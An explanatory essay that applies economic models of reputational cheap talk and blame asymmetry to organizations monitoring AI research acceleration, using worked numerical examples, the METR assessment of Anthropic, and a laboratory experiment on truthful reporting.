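# How reputation distorts experts' warnings, and what this means for monitors of AI progress

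## Monitors of AI progress and the ways a report can be wrong

A monitor of AI progress is a person or body that gathers evidence on how fast artificial intelligence is advancing and reports an assessment to others. Outsiders have few other ways of finding out, because much of the relevant evidence is inside the companies that build the most capable systems. A monitor's audience is the people who use its reports to decide what to do, such as ministers, regulators and company boards. Its evaluators are the people who judge its competence. The two groups may be the same people, or the evaluators may be funders, employers, journalists and fellow researchers who will never act on the reports. A monitor that cares what evaluators think may have a reason to report something other than what it believes. Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1990s, mostly among forecasters of economic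 growth and company earnings.

Four kinds of organization monitor AI progress. The first is independent evaluators, such as METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers spent about eleven weeks between August and October 2026 working with the internal data and staff of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and published their conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Governments also run their own institutes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute among the bodies that tested that model before its release. Forecasting groups estimate future progress more than current progress. One of them, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a dated scenario in which AI comes to automate its own development.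 Finally, the laboratories monitor themselves. Anthropic, for example, publishes a system card with each model it releases, which describes the tests its staff ran and the risks they found.

### The quantity in question

"AI progress" is too vague a phrase for anyone to be right or wrong about, so it helps to focus on one number, AI acceleration, which is how much using AI speeds up AI research. A factor of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and a factor of 2 means that researchers do in one year what would have taken them two without it. The number matters because if AI speeds up the building of better AI, the better AI may speed it up further, leaving everyone else less time to prepare.

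One laboratory also uses a factor of 2 as its own threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development. One good quarter would not count as sustained, and a speed-up from buying more chips or hiring more people would not count as attributable to AI.

The true size of AI acceleration is what economists would call the state, the fact that the monitor is trying to assess. Nobody can observe it directly, since it compares what happened with what the same researchers would have managed without AI. The monitor has only a signal, its own noisy evidence about the state. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main statistical evidence was an estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models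 had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Even a perfect measurement of that growth would not reveal the state, because METR attributed most, but not all, of the extra growth to AI, and researchers were already getting some help from AI in the comparison period. Other evidence came in different units, such as the estimate by staff who used the most capable internal model that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A monitor has to combine all this into one figure, and two competent people could arrive at different figures.

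The signal is also private, so evaluators usually see what an expert reports and have to guess at what the expert saw. In an extreme case, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, so readers received the conclusions without most of the grounds for them.

The prior is what everyone expects of the state before the monitor reports, and it has a centre and a spread. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz recalled in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve themselves) that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Although this is one researcher's expectation, a figure near 1.2 is a defensible stand-in for the centre of informed opinion before METR published.

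### The honest report

How far a surprising signal should move a monitor away from what everyone expected depends on how much weight each deserves. The usual measure of that weight is precision, which is one divided by the variance. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the typical distance of a value from the average.) A narrow spread means high precision. If we treat METR's interval as roughly bell-shaped, which it is not quite, its standard deviation is about a third and its precision is about 9.

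Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, set the problem up in a form that carries over to AI monitors with little change. The state follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, around the prior mean. Each forecaster's signal follows another normal distribution around the true state. Write m for the prior mean, v for the prior's precision, s for the signal and t for the signal's precision. The honest report, the monitor's best estimate after combining signal and prior, is then a weighted average:

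h = [t/(t+v)]s + [v/(t+v)]m

The two weights add up to one, and each source of information counts in proportion to its precision.

As a running example, suppose everyone expects AI acceleration to be about 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A monitor studies the evidence, which taken alone gives an estimate of 2.0, also with a standard deviation of 0.4. The prior and this signal have the same precision (1/0.16, or 6.25), so each gets a weight of one half, and the honest report is their average, 1.6.

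These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast. A bell curve centred on 1.2 with that spread implies a 31% chance of a factor below 1, which would mean AI is slowing research down. Few people who follow the field would now put the chance that high, but the rest of the analysis does not depend on that part of the curve.

The same signal leads to different honest reports depending on how precise it is. If the standard deviation of the evidence doubles to 0.8, the weight on the signal falls to one fifth and the honest report to 1.36. If it halves to 0.2, the weight rises to four fifths and the report to 1.84. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. When measurement gets worse, an honest monitor has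 to rely more on the prior, even if the prior comes from a period of slower progress, so a cautious report can come from a candid person with poor measurements.

The monitor reports 1.6 after seeing evidence for 2.0 because signals are noisy, and a reading far above what everyone expected is more likely to contain an upward error than a downward one. This adjustment isn't timid, since in this model the honest report minimizes the average squared error. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) makes the same point without algebra: an honest prediction typically falls between what the public believes and what the forecaster's private information suggests, because the forecaster takes both into account.

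Honest reports vary less than the things they are about, which misleads people who study forecasters' records. In the running example, the true factor has a standard deviation of 0.4 around 1.2, while honest reports have a standard deviation of only 0.28. If the true factor is 2.0, honest monitors will report 1.6 on average, which is 0.4 too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen remark that the popular press often takes such a pattern as evidence of herd behaviour, although honest forecasters with imperfect information produce it too.

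The better test groups the record by the value the monitor reported, then compares that value with the average of the true values. If the reports were honest, the true values on all the occasions when a monitor reported 1.6 should average 1.6, because errors above and below cancel out. If they average 1.9 instead, the monitor has either been withholding information or misjudged how good its evidence was, and the test alone cannot distinguish between the two. The test also needs a long record and a true value that somebody eventually observes, neither of which yet exists for AI acceleration, though both exist for economic growth forecasts.

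Disagreement between monitors is weak evidence of dishonesty for a similar reason. A second monitor with the same prior and an equally precise signal of 1.4 would honestly report 1.3. Ottaviani and Sørensen add that forecasters may interpret the same public data using different models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had not declared crossed. So this difference between METR and Anthropic could in principle have been honest.

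### From an estimate to a warning

Audiences often want to know whether to worry, not just what the estimate is. A monitor who answers yes or no turns the estimate into a decision about whether to warn. If the warning is that AI acceleration has reached a factor of 2, four outcomes are possible, depending on whether the monitor warns and whether acceleration has reached that factor.

| | The factor has reached 2 | The factor is below 2 |
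|---|---|---|
| **The monitor warns** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The monitor does not warn** | Miss | Correct silence |

Even an honest monitor will sometimes raise a false alarm or miss a real case. In the running example, combining the signal with the prior gives a bell curve centered on 1.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.28. The chance that the threshold of 2 has been passed is then roughly 8%, up from about 2% before the signal arrived. A monitor who warned every time it faced such evidence would raise eleven or twelve false alarms for each correct warning, while one who never warned would miss every real case. The signal would have to be 2.8 for the best estimate to reach 2.

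Whether 8% is enough to warn on depends on how bad a miss would be compared with a false alarm, which the formula for h does not take into account. A monitor who thinks a miss would be catastrophic has a good reason to warn at a low probability, but not to publish an estimate of 2.2 while believing 1.6. If the monitor publishes the estimate they believe, the audience can weigh the harm of each error for itself. It cannot easily recover that estimate from one already adjusted for caution.

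### Reputation and material interest

So far we have assumed that the monitor wants only to be accurate. Real monitors also have other goals, two of which are easy to confuse.

One reason a report can be wrong is that the organization behind it has a material or political interest in what the audience does. A laboratory has a strong interest of this kind. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the same month that METR's findings came out, and quoted Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions partly on the ground that the details were "commercially sensitive". It is unclear which way such an interest would push a reported figure, since a high one might impress investors but also alarm regulators. A government institute could face similar political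 pressure if its ministers had already committed themselves to a policy.

The other is the wish to be thought competent, which requires no stake in the audience's decision. Ottaviani and Sørensen isolate this wish by assuming that forecasters cannot influence what they are forecasting, do not care what investors do with the forecasts, and want only for the market to believe that they are well informed. They use "partisan" for forecasters whose payoff depends on the audience's decisions, such as a stock analyst who would gain if clients bought, and leave those to a separate literature.

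Two thought experiments help to tell material motives from reputational ones. If the audience will read the report and do nothing, a material interest gives no reason to misreport, while a wish to look competent gives as much reason as before. If the report is anonymous, only the material motive remains. Something close to the second experiment is feasible, and Marinovic and colleagues discuss comparing anonymous surveys of forecasters with signed ones to detect strategic reporting.

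The distinction matters in practice because the usual safeguards for independence deal with material interest. METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its work, as KSL reported, although AI companies give it free usage and access to their models. Such rules weaken the motive to please whoever pays, but not the motive to look well informed. They could even strengthen the latter, because an organisation that sells nothing and has no authority over anyone has little to rely on besides its reputation.

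### Three ways to misreport

Economists disagree about whether reputation distorts forecasts. There is a reasonable argument that it doesn't, since evaluators want accuracy and a monitor who wants their good opinion should therefore give them the most accurate report it can. Ottaviani and Sørensen quote Keane and Runkle, who argued that financial analysts' published forecasts can be trusted to reflect their real expectations because the analysts' livelihoods depend on accuracy. They also quote Dean Croushore, who suspected that some participants in forecasting surveys move their forecasts toward the consensus for fear of bad publicity if they are wrong, while others make unusually bold forecasts to stand out.

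A monitor whose honest report is 1.6 could distort it in three ways. It could understate, publishing something between 1.2 and 1.6, closer to what everybody already expected. If the signal had come in below the prior, the same pull toward the expected value would have produced an overstatement. It could conform, moving toward what other monitors have published. Some of that movement would be legitimate, because the other monitors' reports carry information from their own signals, and only movement beyond what that information justifies is distortion. Conforming would lower the number if the other monitors were at 1.3 and raise it if they were at 2.5. Or the monitor could exaggerate, publishing 2.2 for the chance of being known as the one who predicted it. Marinovic and colleagues see a reason to do this, because the most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of attention.

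These pressures cannot all prevail at once, and an outsider who sees only the published number cannot tell which of them, if any, affected it. Does a monitor that wants to seem competent publish a number below its honest estimate, close to its peers' numbers, or above both?

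## Why wanting to look well informed pulls reports toward what people already expect

The best-known explanation in economic theory is that a monitor that wants to look well informed publishes a number below its honest estimate whenever its evidence is higher than people expected. An honest number would reveal how surprising the evidence was, and surprising evidence is more likely to be wrong. Economists call this reputational cheap talk, where "cheap" means that the report itself has no direct consequences for the monitor. Ottaviani and Sørensen developed the version that best fits a monitor publishing a single figure.

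### Why trusting evaluators do not get honest reports

The model has four steps. First, the monitor sees its signal. The monitor's talent determines how precise the signal is, but neither the monitor nor the evaluators know how talented the monitor is. (The t in the formula for the honest report is the signal's precision after allowing for this uncertainty.) Second, the monitor publishes its report. Third, the evaluators learn the true state. Fourth, they use the report and the state to revise their opinion of the monitor's talent, and that opinion is all the monitor cares about.

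The evaluators want to know how good the monitor's evidence was, since they would be relying on the quality of its evidence next time. They infer from the report which signal the monitor received, then check how far that signal was from the truth. Talented monitors tend to get signals close to the truth, so a smaller gap makes the monitor look better.

Suppose the evaluators take every report to be honest. In the running example, everyone expects an AI acceleration factor of 1.2, the monitor's signal is 2.0 and its honest report is 1.6. The evaluators know that an honest monitor gives its signal a weight of one half, so they double the report's distance from 1.2 and correctly conclude that the signal was 2.0. But the monitor's best estimate is 1.6, so it expects its signal to turn out 0.4 too high, and an honest report would expose that error.

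The monitor would look best, on average, if the evaluators thought its signal had been 1.6. To give them that impression, it has to publish what an honest monitor with a signal of 1.6 would publish, which is halfway between 1.6 and 1.2, or 1.4. In effect it applies the honest formula twice, first to reach its best estimate and then again as if that estimate were its signal. The general formula for the shaded report d is

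d = [t/(t+v)]²s + (1 − [t/(t+v)]²)m

In the example, the weight on the signal drops from one half to one quarter.

The monitor's reputation gains considerably from shading. After seeing its signal, the monitor expects the signal that evaluators infer to differ from the truth by an average of 0.42 if it reports honestly and 0.23 if it shades. Shading makes it look better whenever the factor turns out to be below 1.8, which it thinks is 76% likely. But the audience gets a less accurate number, with an expected squared error 50% larger than that of the honest one.

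In this model, the monitor shades its report toward what people already expect even though the evaluators will eventually learn the truth. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026), a theoretical paper about panels of experts, treats it as known that career concerns distort advice even in these conditions. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that the incentive to shade remains if evaluators see only a noisy reading of the truth, or if they judge several forecasts together. A noisy reading is the most that evaluators of AI monitors could hope for.

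Less sophisticated evaluators would get a better report. If they mistook the published number for the monitor's raw evidence, a monitor that wanted to seem to have had a signal of 1.6 would publish 1.6, which is the honest report. Evaluators who committed in advance to scoring the published number by its error would also get the honest report. The report is distorted when evaluators know enough statistics to infer the signal from the published number and also trust the monitor.

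### When evaluators see through the shading

Evaluators might eventually learn that monitors shade their reports, and start to read a report of 1.4 as a sign that the signal was 2.0. The monitor still wants them to think its signal was 1.6, so it now has to publish 1.3. If the evaluators adjust again, it has to publish 1.25. Each round halves the distance between the report and 1.2.

No round of this process is stable, because any rule that lets evaluators recover the exact signal gives the monitor a reason to break the rule. Economists would say that there is no fully revealing equilibrium. (An equilibrium here is a pattern of behaviour in which the monitor does the best it can given how evaluators interpret its reports, and they interpret them correctly.)

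A report can be stable if it is too vague for evaluators to infer the monitor's exact signal. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen construct, the monitor in effect says only "high" or "low", depending on whether its signal was above or below the prior mean, here 1.2. A monitor with a signal above 1.2 thinks the true factor is probably above 1.2 too, in which case evaluators will think better of a monitor that said "high". It therefore has no reason to say "low", and no need to hide how extreme its signal was, since signals of 1.3 and 2.0 produce the same word.

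If the monitor has to publish a number, the natural translation of each word is the average state when the monitor uses that word. The two values are

m ± √(2t/(πv(v+t)))

In the running example, honest reports follow a bell curve centred on 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The upper half of any bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the centre, and the lower half averages the same distance below it. So "high" corresponds to an average of about 1.43, and "low" to about 0.97.

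The table shows what a monitor in the running example would publish after a strong signal and a weak one, depending on how its evaluators interpret reports.

| How evaluators interpret the report | Published after a signal of 2.0 | Published after a signal of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| As the monitor's raw evidence | 1.60 (honest) | 1.25 (honest) |
| As the monitor's honest best estimate | 1.40 | 1.23 |
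| With full knowledge of the monitor's motives | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The reports in the last row are unbiased on average. When the monitor publishes 1.43, the true factor averages 1.43 across all the signals that could have led to that report. This monitor would pass the test of grouping past reports by value and comparing each group with what happened. A monitor that shades would fail, because the truth would average 1.6 when it published 1.4. So a good record on this test is evidence against shading, but it doesn't show that the monitor told its audience everything it knew.

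We can measure the loss by how much the reports reduce the audience's average squared error, compared with relying on the prior alone. In the running example, honest reports would reduce it by half. Shaded reports that the audience takes at face value would reduce it by three eighths, and the two-value reports by only about a third, so the audience ends up slightly worse informed when evaluators are shrewd than when they are naive. There is also an equilibrium in which the monitor always gives the same report and everyone ignores it.

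In *Professional advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied a different kind of signal, in which talent is the chance that the expert's evidence is informative rather than pure noise. They proved that no equilibrium has more than two effective messages, so the expert can communicate the direction of the evidence but not its strength. But they also found a variant of the signal that allows three messages, so the limit of two isn't universal.

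Their results are bleaker when people already feel fairly sure of the answer. If there are only two possible states and everyone thinks one of them is more than two-thirds likely, no expert can credibly communicate anything, however good their reputation. The expert would want to name the likely state whatever the evidence showed, so the evaluators learn nothing from the report. If an expert has a 50% chance of having informative evidence, evaluators can learn anything only if the prior is between about 49.3% and 50.7%.

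These extreme figures depend on the assumption that no single signal can be very convincing. In the running example, signals follow a bell curve, so a surprising enough signal can outweigh any prior, and the "high" or "low" equilibrium always exists. I therefore put more weight on the general result that reputation makes reports coarse than on the exact number of messages.

A monitor might publish only "threshold reached" or "threshold not reached" because its audience asked for a yes or no, so coarse reports don't prove that a monitor is motivated by reputation.

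### How shading can last

If evaluators fully understand the monitor's motives, they adjust for any consistent bias, so shading lasts only if we relax some part of the basic model. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention two ways this can happen.

Evaluators may not realize that a monitor shades its reports toward what they expect. They can find out only by comparing many of its reports with what turned out to be true, and nobody has such a record for AI acceleration. They could therefore trust the monitor for years, and it would still have a reason to publish an estimate of 1.4 when it believed 1.6.

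The monitor also cares about the accuracy of the number it publishes, which can make a bias stable rather than remove it. If inaccuracy carried no penalty, the monitor would shade its report further each time readers adjusted for the shading. When inaccuracy does carry a penalty, each further step away from the honest report brings a larger one, so the shading can stop growing.

In the running example, suppose the monitor wants to minimize the squared error of its report plus 0.08 times the squared gap between the truth and the signal that evaluators infer. The second term represents its concern with reputation. There is then a stable rule under which a monitor with a signal of 2.0 publishes 1.52. Because the evaluators know the rule, they correctly infer the signal. The monitor has no reason to go back to its honest estimate of 1.6, because they would then infer a signal of 2.2.

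The evaluators in this case lose nothing, but a minister who took the figure of 1.52 at face value would underestimate AI acceleration. A monitor's evaluators may be other researchers who know how to correct its figures, while the people who act on those figures may not know how.

A mild concern with reputation can thus produce a small bias that experts can undo, but a stronger one destroys information. In this example, no such simple rule is stable once the weight on reputation exceeds one eighth. Similarly, *Professional advice* extends the two-message limit to experts who also care about the decisions people make on their advice, as long as they care enough about reputation.

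### Toward what evaluators expect, not toward calm

The monitor in the running example sounds calmer than it should, but only because its evaluators expected little acceleration. Suppose that a few years later, evaluators expect a factor of 2.0, and the monitor finds evidence of a slowdown that on its own suggests a factor of 1.2. If the prior and the evidence are equally precise, the monitor's honest report is again 1.6. But if evaluators trust its reports, it now has a reason to publish 1.8.

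So a monitor that believes the right figure is 1.6 could publish 1.4 when people expect little and 1.8 when they expect a lot. If readers had learned to treat all monitors as too cautious and adjusted every figure upward, they would make the second error worse.

In *Professional advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen find the same thing in a more extreme form. If evaluators are confident enough that the state is high, and believe the expert is truthful, then every expert wants to exaggerate upward, even one whose evidence was already above what people expected. The only exception is an expert who already has the highest possible signal. If evaluators are confident that the state is low, experts want to exaggerate downward. The pull is toward the middle only when the prior is reasonably balanced.

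Different evaluators may also expect different things. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that everyone shares the same prior, which is a significant simplification for a field as divided as AI forecasting. If a monitor's funders expected a factor of 2.0 and the academics who review its work expected 1.2, the same reasoning suggests that the monitor would be pulled toward both figures. The stronger pull would presumably come from the group whose opinion mattered more to the monitor's future.

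Wanting to look well informed leads to caution for its own sake only under some further assumption. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), for instance, assumes that the expert's two options are unequal from the start. The expert chooses between a safe recommendation, which the client always follows, and a risky one, which the client is more likely to follow if the expert has a good reputation. In the model of the professional forecaster, by contrast, no number is inherently safer than another, and a high number is risky only if evaluators expected a low one.

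*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a theoretical economics paper on cheap talk, calls slanting reports toward the audience's prior beliefs a common theme of this literature, but notes that in some models reputation pushes experts away from those beliefs. In particular, a monitor that privately knows how talented it is may have a reason to exaggerate.

### When a monitor has no reason to misreport

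The monitor has an incentive to shade its report only if there is a prior and its evidence is noisy. If nobody had any expectation about AI acceleration, the monitor's best estimate would equal its signal, and it would have nothing to shade toward. If its evidence were perfect, it would know the true factor, and no other report could make it look better informed.

Neither condition holds for AI acceleration, but we can see what happens as we approach them. If the standard deviation of the evidence falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the honest report is 1.84 and the shaded one 1.71, so the monitor still moves four fifths as far from 1.2 as it should. If the standard deviation rises to 0.8, the honest report is 1.36 and the shaded one 1.23, so the monitor moves only a fifth as far as it should. Concern for reputation therefore leads a monitor to discount weak evidence more than its weakness justifies.

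This suggests that monitors will find it easiest to be honest about questions so new that nobody has a view on them yet. Conversely, we should be most suspicious when a monitor with weak evidence confirms something that everyone already believed. (It might still be right, of course. What everyone believes is often a good guide.)

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that full honesty is a fragile exception when experts' signals can take any value in a range and reveal something about their ability. Even if honest reporting were an equilibrium for some prior and some way of valuing reputation, an arbitrarily small change in these would generally destroy it.

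One exception they find is an expert who sees either the exact truth or pure noise, without knowing which. Suppose a monitor obtains a document that gives the true factor as 1.73, and the document is either genuine or invented. If the monitor reports 1.73, it has a real chance of being exactly right, which would show that it had a good source. Any other number has practically no chance of being exactly right, so the monitor does best to report what it saw. Most evidence about AI progress is different, because a benchmark result or a staff survey is usually somewhat informative and somewhat wrong.

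Competition between monitors need not make their reports more or less honest. In the same paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if experts' errors are independent and each expert cares about its ability relative to the others, then under fairly standard assumptions about preferences, each behaves just as it would alone. A monitor cannot change what evaluators conclude about a rival's ability, so it can only try to improve its own reputation. The result does not cover contests in which the most accurate forecaster takes the whole prize.

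Honesty is also easier to sustain when the evidence is a simple yes or no. Suppose a monitor's evidence indicates only whether AI acceleration has reached a factor of 2. There is a 50% chance that this evidence is perfect, and otherwise it is no better than a coin toss, so it is right 75% of the time. With only two possible reports, the monitor can't move its report slightly toward what people expect and has to either report its evidence honestly or say the opposite.

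A monitor facing trusting evaluators will tell the truth as long as its evidence is more likely to be right than wrong, which here requires a prior probability between 25% and 75%. Outside that range, it does better by reporting what people already expect. If everyone is 80% sure that the factor is still below 2, a monitor with evidence that it has reached 2 should put the chance that it has at only 43%. A warning would probably turn out to be wrong and make the monitor look uninformed, so the monitor has a reason to stay silent. If everyone is instead 80% sure that the factor has reached 2, a monitor with evidence that it hasn't should still put the chance that it has at 57%, so it has a reason to issue a warning against its own evidence.

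The audience would want to hear about a 43% chance of something serious. In this model, the monitor suppresses its evidence only because it doesn't want to look badly informed. It doesn't fear public anger or care what the audience does.

### A laboratory test

This theory is hard to test on real forecasters because researchers can see their published forecasts but rarely the evidence they had. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) solved this problem in *Looking into Crystal Balls* by supplying the evidence themselves. They recruited 94 people at Bocconi University's experimental laboratory and assigned each to be a reporter or an evaluator for 64 rounds, with partners changing at random.

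The experiment used balls with a coloured shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. The core's colour was the state, and the shell's colour was the reporter's signal. In each round the ball was equally likely to come from an informative urn, in which every shell matched its core, or an uninformative one, in which half the shells were blue and half orange regardless of the core's colour. The type of urn corresponds to the monitor's talent, and neither player knew which urn the ball came from.

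Before seeing the shell, the reporter chose either to report its colour truthfully or to say "blue" regardless. The evaluator then saw the report and the core, and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher, and the evaluator earned more when it was more accurate.

The researchers varied how strongly everyone expected blue: in some rounds 6 of the 10 cores in each urn were blue, and in others 8 were. With 6 blue cores, a reporter who sees an orange shell should think the core is orange with probability two thirds, so saying "orange" is the better choice if the evaluator is trusting. With 8 blue cores, the core is still more likely to be blue even after the reporter sees an orange shell, so saying "blue" is the better choice. The two priors, 60% and 80%, fall on either side of the 75% limit in the yes-or-no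 case above.

The table below shows how often experienced reporters chose the truthful plan. The first row comes from the main experiment. The other two come from additional sessions, in which a computer program played the evaluator.

| Evaluator | 6 of 10 cores blue | 8 of 10 cores blue |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 49% | 37% |
| Program that assumes every reporter is truthful | 66% | 34% |
| Program that learns from experience how truthful reporters are | 47% | 37% |

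Reporters hid the surprising colour more often when the prior was stronger (49% versus 37%, a statistically significant difference), which supports the main prediction. Misreporting was also common with the weaker prior, where honesty could have been an equilibrium. I don't think we should make too much of this, because given how the evaluators actually behaved, telling the truth in that condition would have raised a reporter's expected rating by only about 2 points out of 100. With the stronger prior, misreporting raised it by about 10 points.

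The averages hide large differences between reporters. Meloso and colleagues found that 41% misreported most of the time under both priors, and 30% were mostly truthful under both, even when telling the truth cost them money. Only 15% were mostly truthful with the weaker prior and mostly untruthful with the stronger one, which is how reporters should behave if evaluators trust them. The researchers suggest that an aversion to lying could explain the consistently truthful group. The basic theory leaves out this motive, which might be stronger in a profession where misreporting is a serious offence than in a game where the rules allow it.

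The evaluators surprised the researchers more. When many reporters say "blue" regardless of what they saw, a "blue" report contains little information about the urn, so evaluators should react little to whether it proves correct. Reporters misreported more often with the stronger prior, so evaluators should have reacted less in that condition, but they reacted more. When a "blue" report proved wrong, evaluators on average put the chance of an informative urn at 35% with the weaker prior and 30% with the stronger one. If they had known how often reporters misreported, they would have said 40% and 44%.

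This behaviour fits a learning model in which evaluators mistake accuracy for honesty. Accuracy doesn't establish honesty, because a reporter who always said "blue" was right 80% of the time when 8 of the 10 cores were blue. A monitor of AI progress who always repeated the conventional view would likewise be right whenever that view was, and evaluators could easily mistake this for honesty. In the experiment, the mistake did some good because it led evaluators to punish wrong reports of "blue" heavily. This made misreporting less profitable, though still more profitable than telling the truth.

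The sessions with computer programs help explain why honesty was rare even with the weaker prior. With that prior, about two thirds of reporters' plans were truthful when the program treated everyone as truthful. When the program had to learn how far to trust reporters, the reporters behaved much as they did with human evaluators. Reporters seem able to learn that honesty benefits them, but only if evaluators trust them consistently. Evaluators who have met a few dishonest reporters have good reason to withhold that trust.

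Trust encouraged honesty in this experiment but encourages shading in the running example because the reporters had different options. A monitor choosing from a continuous range of numbers can gain by moving its report a little toward the prior, while a reporter in the experiment could only tell the truth or say the opposite. The experiment therefore tests the yes-or-no theory, not the formula that predicts a report of 1.4 instead of 1.6. The design also limited how reporters could lie, since they could hide an orange shell but could not falsely claim to have seen one.

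Even so, the result is more impressive compared with other experiments on communication. In most games where an adviser wants to influence what the listener does, participants reveal more than the theory predicts. Here, with the weaker prior, they revealed less than the theory allows. Meloso and colleagues conclude that firms should trust experts most when the answer to a question is still very uncertain, and discount their advice when the firm already has a good idea of the answer.

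More recent experiments have mostly studied groups of experts. In *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, Renes and Visser (2025) varied whether committee members cared only about how a project turned out or also about how evaluators assessed them, and whether evaluators saw only the committee's decision or also heard members state how confident they were. This resembles a monitoring organization whose staff have to agree on a public assessment, but it adds interactions between experts that the single-monitor theory leaves out. A direct test of shading would give each participant a numerical signal of known precision and let them report any number.

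## Blame for false alarms and the threshold for warning

A monitor that only wants to look well informed minds a false alarm no more than a miss. In practice, evaluators can penalize one error much more than the other, because they also blame monitors for the consequences, such as money spent on a danger that never arrived or a disaster that nobody had warned about. Fear of blame can silence a monitor even when it has good evidence and its evaluators know the evidence is good.

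### Two thresholds

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a harm L, and people take it only if the monitor warns them. Write p for the probability that the harm will occur if nobody acts. A warning costs society C for certain and saves it L with probability p, so society gains from a warning when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L

If the precaution costs 1 and the harm would cost 100, society should want to hear about any risk above 1%.

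The monitor bears neither of these costs. It faces blame of size F if it warns and nothing happens, and blame of size M if it stays silent and the harm occurs. Its expected blame is (1 − p)F if it warns and pM if it doesn't, so a monitor that wants to minimize blame will warn only when

p > F/(F + M)

If F is 1 and M is 4, this threshold is 20%. In this example, evaluators blame experts four times as much for a miss as for a false alarm, but experts still don't report any risk between 1% and 20%.

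Suppose a monitor faces a hundred separate risks, each with a probability of 10%. If it warns about all of them, society spends 100 on precautions and avoids about ten disasters that would have cost 1,000 in total. But the monitor also raises about ninety false alarms and receives 90 units of blame. If it said nothing, it would miss about ten disasters and receive only 40 units of blame.

The two thresholds agree only if blame is proportional to harm. Society loses C from a false alarm and L − C from a miss, since it saves C by not taking the precaution. In the example, evaluators would have to blame a miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm. This gets harder to arrange as the potential harm grows, because L has no obvious limit but M is limited, since a monitor can lose its job or reputation only once. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 100, society's threshold would fall to 0.01% and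 the monitor's would still be 20%.

In the running example, the monitor's evidence implied a chance of about 8% that AI acceleration had passed a factor of 2. With the losses assumed here, that is well above society's threshold for warning but well below the monitor's. The yes-or-no monitor in the previous section had an even higher threshold, because it warned only if the event was more likely than not, as if F and M were equal.

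Evaluators often can't tell afterwards whether the danger was real, because the precaution worked. If a laboratory halts a training run after a warning and nothing bad happens, nobody observes what would have happened if the run had continued. Suppose evaluators treat every uneventful outcome after a warning as a false alarm. The monitor then suffers F whenever it warns, and its threshold rises from F/(F + M), which assumes evaluators can tell, to F/M, or 25% in the example. If they also blamed misses no more than false alarms, the monitor would never warn.

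But few monitors care only about blame. If a monitor also counts society's losses at a tenth of their actual size, its threshold falls from 20% to about 7%, and the 8% in the running example is just enough for a warning. If it counts them in full, the threshold is about 2%. When the potential harm is large, even a modest concern for the public closes most of the gap, so the simple model probably exaggerates how much goes unreported.

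### How many false alarms a rare disaster is worth

The AI safety researcher Katja Grace defends frequent false alarms in *how much should the ideal person*, a post on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet. She argues that warnings usually concern very bad events, so they are worth making even when the probability is low, and most of the events people rightly warn about will not happen. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, a shepherd should accept up to 99 false alarms to prevent one massacre. This is the C/L threshold again, with a ratio of 1 to 100.

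Grace points out that the boy in the fable was lying, but people now say "crying wolf" about anyone who openly worried about something that turned out fine. Several people have asked her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf about some earlier GPT model. Her first impulse was to say that she could recall no such case, but she came to think this would concede that even one warning that didn't come true would be shameful. Anyone who believes that will save their only warning for a danger nobody could deny.

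She also sees the main objection to her argument. If false alarms are not evidence against the person who raised them, an alarmist can keep raising them and always claim that the risk was real but small.

The objection is stronger than it might look. Suppose each warning from an honest monitor has a 1% chance of coming true, an alarmist's warnings never come true, and evaluators think a monitor is equally likely to be either. After one false alarm, they should still think there is a 49.7% chance that the monitor is honest. It would take more than 290 false alarms in a row, each about an independent risk, to lower that chance to 5%. If an honest monitor's warnings came true 10% of the time, 28 would be enough, but no monitor of AI progress is likely to issue even that many comparable warnings before the question is settled. Evaluators who reasoned correctly would therefore barely penalize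 a monitor for a false alarm about a rare disaster, and they would have little chance of detecting an alarmist by waiting to see whether its warnings came true.

Grace proposes collecting much richer records of what a person or movement has predicted, and scoring them. This would work because a monitor that issues one warning of catastrophe a year may also make dozens of ordinary predictions, about benchmark scores or release dates, that soon prove right or wrong. Skill at ordinary predictions is only indirect evidence of judgement about catastrophes, because someone could be excellent at forecasting benchmark scores but still misjudge what they imply.

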